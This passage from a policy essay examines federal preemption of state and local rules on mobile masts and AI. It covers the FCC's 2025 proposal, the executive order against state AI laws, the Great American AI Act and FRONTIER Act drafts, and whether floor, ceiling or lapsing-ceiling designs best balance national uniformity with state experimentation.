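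The bar has also stopped many false alarms from blocking masts. The evidence of harm from masts is weak, and without the bar a local scare could have left a town with poor coverage for years. But Congress would have been fairer to the towns if it had also required the FCC to review its limits regularly.

### The case for one standard

The FCC adopted its proposal, docket 25-276, in September 2025. It asked whether to override local distance and testing rules aimed at emissions, and whether to treat an application as approved if a council misses its deadline of 60 to 150 days. It also proposed a narrower definition of the disguises that councils can protect when a carrier wants to change a mast, so residents would lose some of their power over how masts look as well. According to Wireless Estimator's *FCC's 'Build America' proposal draws widespread opposition as comments top 3,000*, cities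 and counties led the early opposition.

The FCC has reason to think that some towns abuse their powers. Putnam Valley, New York, charges up to $5,000 per foot of height for a new mast, so the fee for a 100-foot mast can reach $500,000. The International Center for Law & Economics, which sides with the FCC, objects to a rule that Albemarle County, Virginia, must refuse any mast whose design doesn't minimise its visibility.

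The United States has more than 19,000 cities, towns and villages, and a mobile carrier could not easily build a network that met a different radio emissions limit in each one. A town that blocks a mast also worsens coverage for people passing through.

Uniform limits matter more for phones than for masts, because a manufacturer can't sell a different phone in every town, while carriers already plan each mast separately. Swiss and Italian carriers run national networks under much stricter limits, though at a higher cost. The need for uniformity is a good reason to have one limit, but it doesn't show what that limit should be, and the FCC should still review it.

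In the same proposal, the FCC asked whether state AI laws hinder carriers that use AI to manage their networks, and what legal theory would allow it to override those laws.

### The fight over state AI laws

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The order also told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws, and states with such laws would lose access to part of a federal broadband grant. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, had to explain when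 federal law overrides state rules on what AI systems produce.

Only the Constitution, an act of Congress, or a regulation that Congress has authorised can override, or preempt, a state law, so a president can't do it by order alone. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, has raised this objection at each step toward preemption. When the FTC proposed in July 2026 to declare laws like Colorado's "impliedly preempted" where they conflict with federal regulation, EPIC replied that the agency lacked the authority.

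Lawsuits may push a state to change its AI rules even when no national standard overrides them. In 2024, Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both challenged it in court. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a law based mainly on notices to consumers. The lawsuits may not have been the main cause, since the governor had doubts about the original law from the start.

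Congress has the power to preempt state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have stopped states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. States could still have regulated what happened once a model was in use. In exchange, leading developers would have faced outside audits.

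Critics thought the states would give up too much. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove the preemption. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

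The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that preemption could begin before federal officials have working tests or certified assessors, leaving a period with neither state nor federal rules.

### The narrower bill

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill in July, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). It would preempt state rules for developers only on disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reports. States could still protect children and apply general laws on privacy, civil rights and consumer protection. The change won over at least one critic, the advocacy group Public Knowledge.

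In some ways the bill is stronger than the state laws it would displace. It would count any loss of control over a model as a critical incident, whereas SB 53 counts it only if someone is killed or injured. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed assessor, who would report at least every six months.

But the timing is still a problem. The bill sets no later start date for preemption, so preemption would bind the states at once, while large developers would have a year to publish their safety frameworks. The largest developers would not have to hire an assessor until a year after the government licensed the first one, and officials would have six months just to write the licensing rules.

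The bill could also leave a permanent gap. Federal duties would apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. Yet the bill would preempt state incident-reporting rules for developers of any AI model. If a smaller company trained a dangerous model using fewer calculations than the threshold, it would have no federal duty to report an incident, and a state could not adopt an AI-specific law requiring it to do so.

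The July bill also dropped the three-year expiry date, so its restriction on the states would never lapse. Officials would have to review the federal safety rules every year, but preemption would continue even if they didn't. By contrast, a final emergency order restricting a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk would lapse after 90 days unless the commerce secretary made a new finding.

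*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that no AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September. Democrats then won control of both chambers from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). On 19 November, Trahan proposed changing the bill to a federal minimum standard, which would override weaker state laws but keep those that protect people better. The president could still veto such a bill. Courts might also struggle to decide which law is more protective if, for example, one requires faster reports and the other covers more kinds of incident.

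### Can states serve as experiments?

Opponents of preemption often borrow an idea from Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a state can serve as a laboratory and try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. When the evidence of harm is weak, letting states try different rules might produce better evidence.

Suppose one state requires chatbots to suggest breaks to teenagers and its neighbour doesn't. If hospital visits for self-harm then fall by 12% in the first state and 8% in the second, the rule may account for the difference of 4 percentage points. This assumes the two states would otherwise have followed the same trend. The comparison would be more convincing if several states adopted the rule in different years.

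The states must also be large enough for a rule's effect to stand out from chance variation. At 27 new psychotic disorders per 100,000 people a year, California would have about 10,500 cases and Wyoming about 160. If a chatbot rule prevented a tenth of them, California's total would fall by about 1,050, roughly ten times the typical chance variation, while Wyoming's would fall by 16, barely more than chance variation. A town of 20,000 has only about one glioma a year, so local limits on masts could never have shown whether radio waves cause cancer. The better argument for local control of masts is that residents should be allowed to be more cautious than the national government.

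Spillovers can ruin the comparison even between large states. If a company finds it simpler to follow California's rule everywhere, people in Texas get the same chatbot and can't serve as a comparison group. This is especially likely for rules on how developers train a model, because they usually train one model for the whole country. Catastrophes don't meet Brandeis's condition, because a pandemic that began with a model built in a state with lax rules would spread to states with strict ones. Until that happened, no state would have had such a pandemic, whatever its rules.

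State experiments may not be very informative either. CSIS finds that the most demanding state bills have failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice have become law. If a law requires what companies already do, comparing states with and without it will show little effect, even if a stricter law would have worked. Colorado replaced its stricter law before the main duties took effect, so nobody could measure their effects.

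States can still learn from each other how to write a law. The Hugging Face hack exposed the gap in California's reporting rules about seven months after they took effect, and legislators elsewhere can avoid the same mistake without waiting for statistics.

### Floor, ceiling or deadline

Congress could choose among three designs:

| Design | May states be stricter? | If the national standard is too weak | If one state raises a false alarm |
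|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | Yes | States can add protection | The cost may spread if companies follow that state's rule everywhere |
| Ceiling | No | The harm continues until the national government acts | The state can't act on it |
| Ceiling that lapses without a timely review | Only after a missed review | States can act if the review is late | The state can't act on it while reviews are on time |

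A national floor, which lets states set stricter rules, works well when the effects of a mistaken rule stay local, but it is riskier for AI development. If each of the 50 states independently had a 5% chance of adopting a burdensome rule against a harmless practice, there would be a 92% chance that at least one did. A developer with a single national model might then have to follow that rule everywhere or withdraw from the state. A mistaken disclosure rule, though, would mostly add some paperwork.

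Congress could therefore set minimum requirements for disclosure and incident reports that states may exceed, and bar states from going beyond federal rules on how developers build their models. The July bill does nearly the reverse, because it would preempt state disclosure rules but doesn't expressly stop a state from restricting development directly.

A ceiling that lapses would address the main weakness of the 1996 Act, which is that carriers benefit when the FCC leaves its limits alone. If towns could set their own limits after a missed review, carriers would have a strong reason to press the FCC to finish on time. The three-year limit in the June draft would not have had this effect, because preemption would have ended whether or not officials reviewed the national standard.

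Congress has already used a similar approach for chemicals. Since 2016, states generally can't adopt new restrictions on a chemical while the EPA is formally assessing its risks. If the EPA misses its deadline, which is three years with a possible six-month extension, the states can act again.

Such a law would have to say what counts as a review, or an agency could meet the deadline with a page of unsupported conclusions. It could end the ceiling if a court finds the agency's reasons inadequate and the agency doesn't supply better ones within a year. Under that rule, towns could have set their own limits from August 2022 because the FCC had not answered the D.C. Circuit. To avoid disruption, existing masts could keep operating under the old limits while the FCC completed its review.
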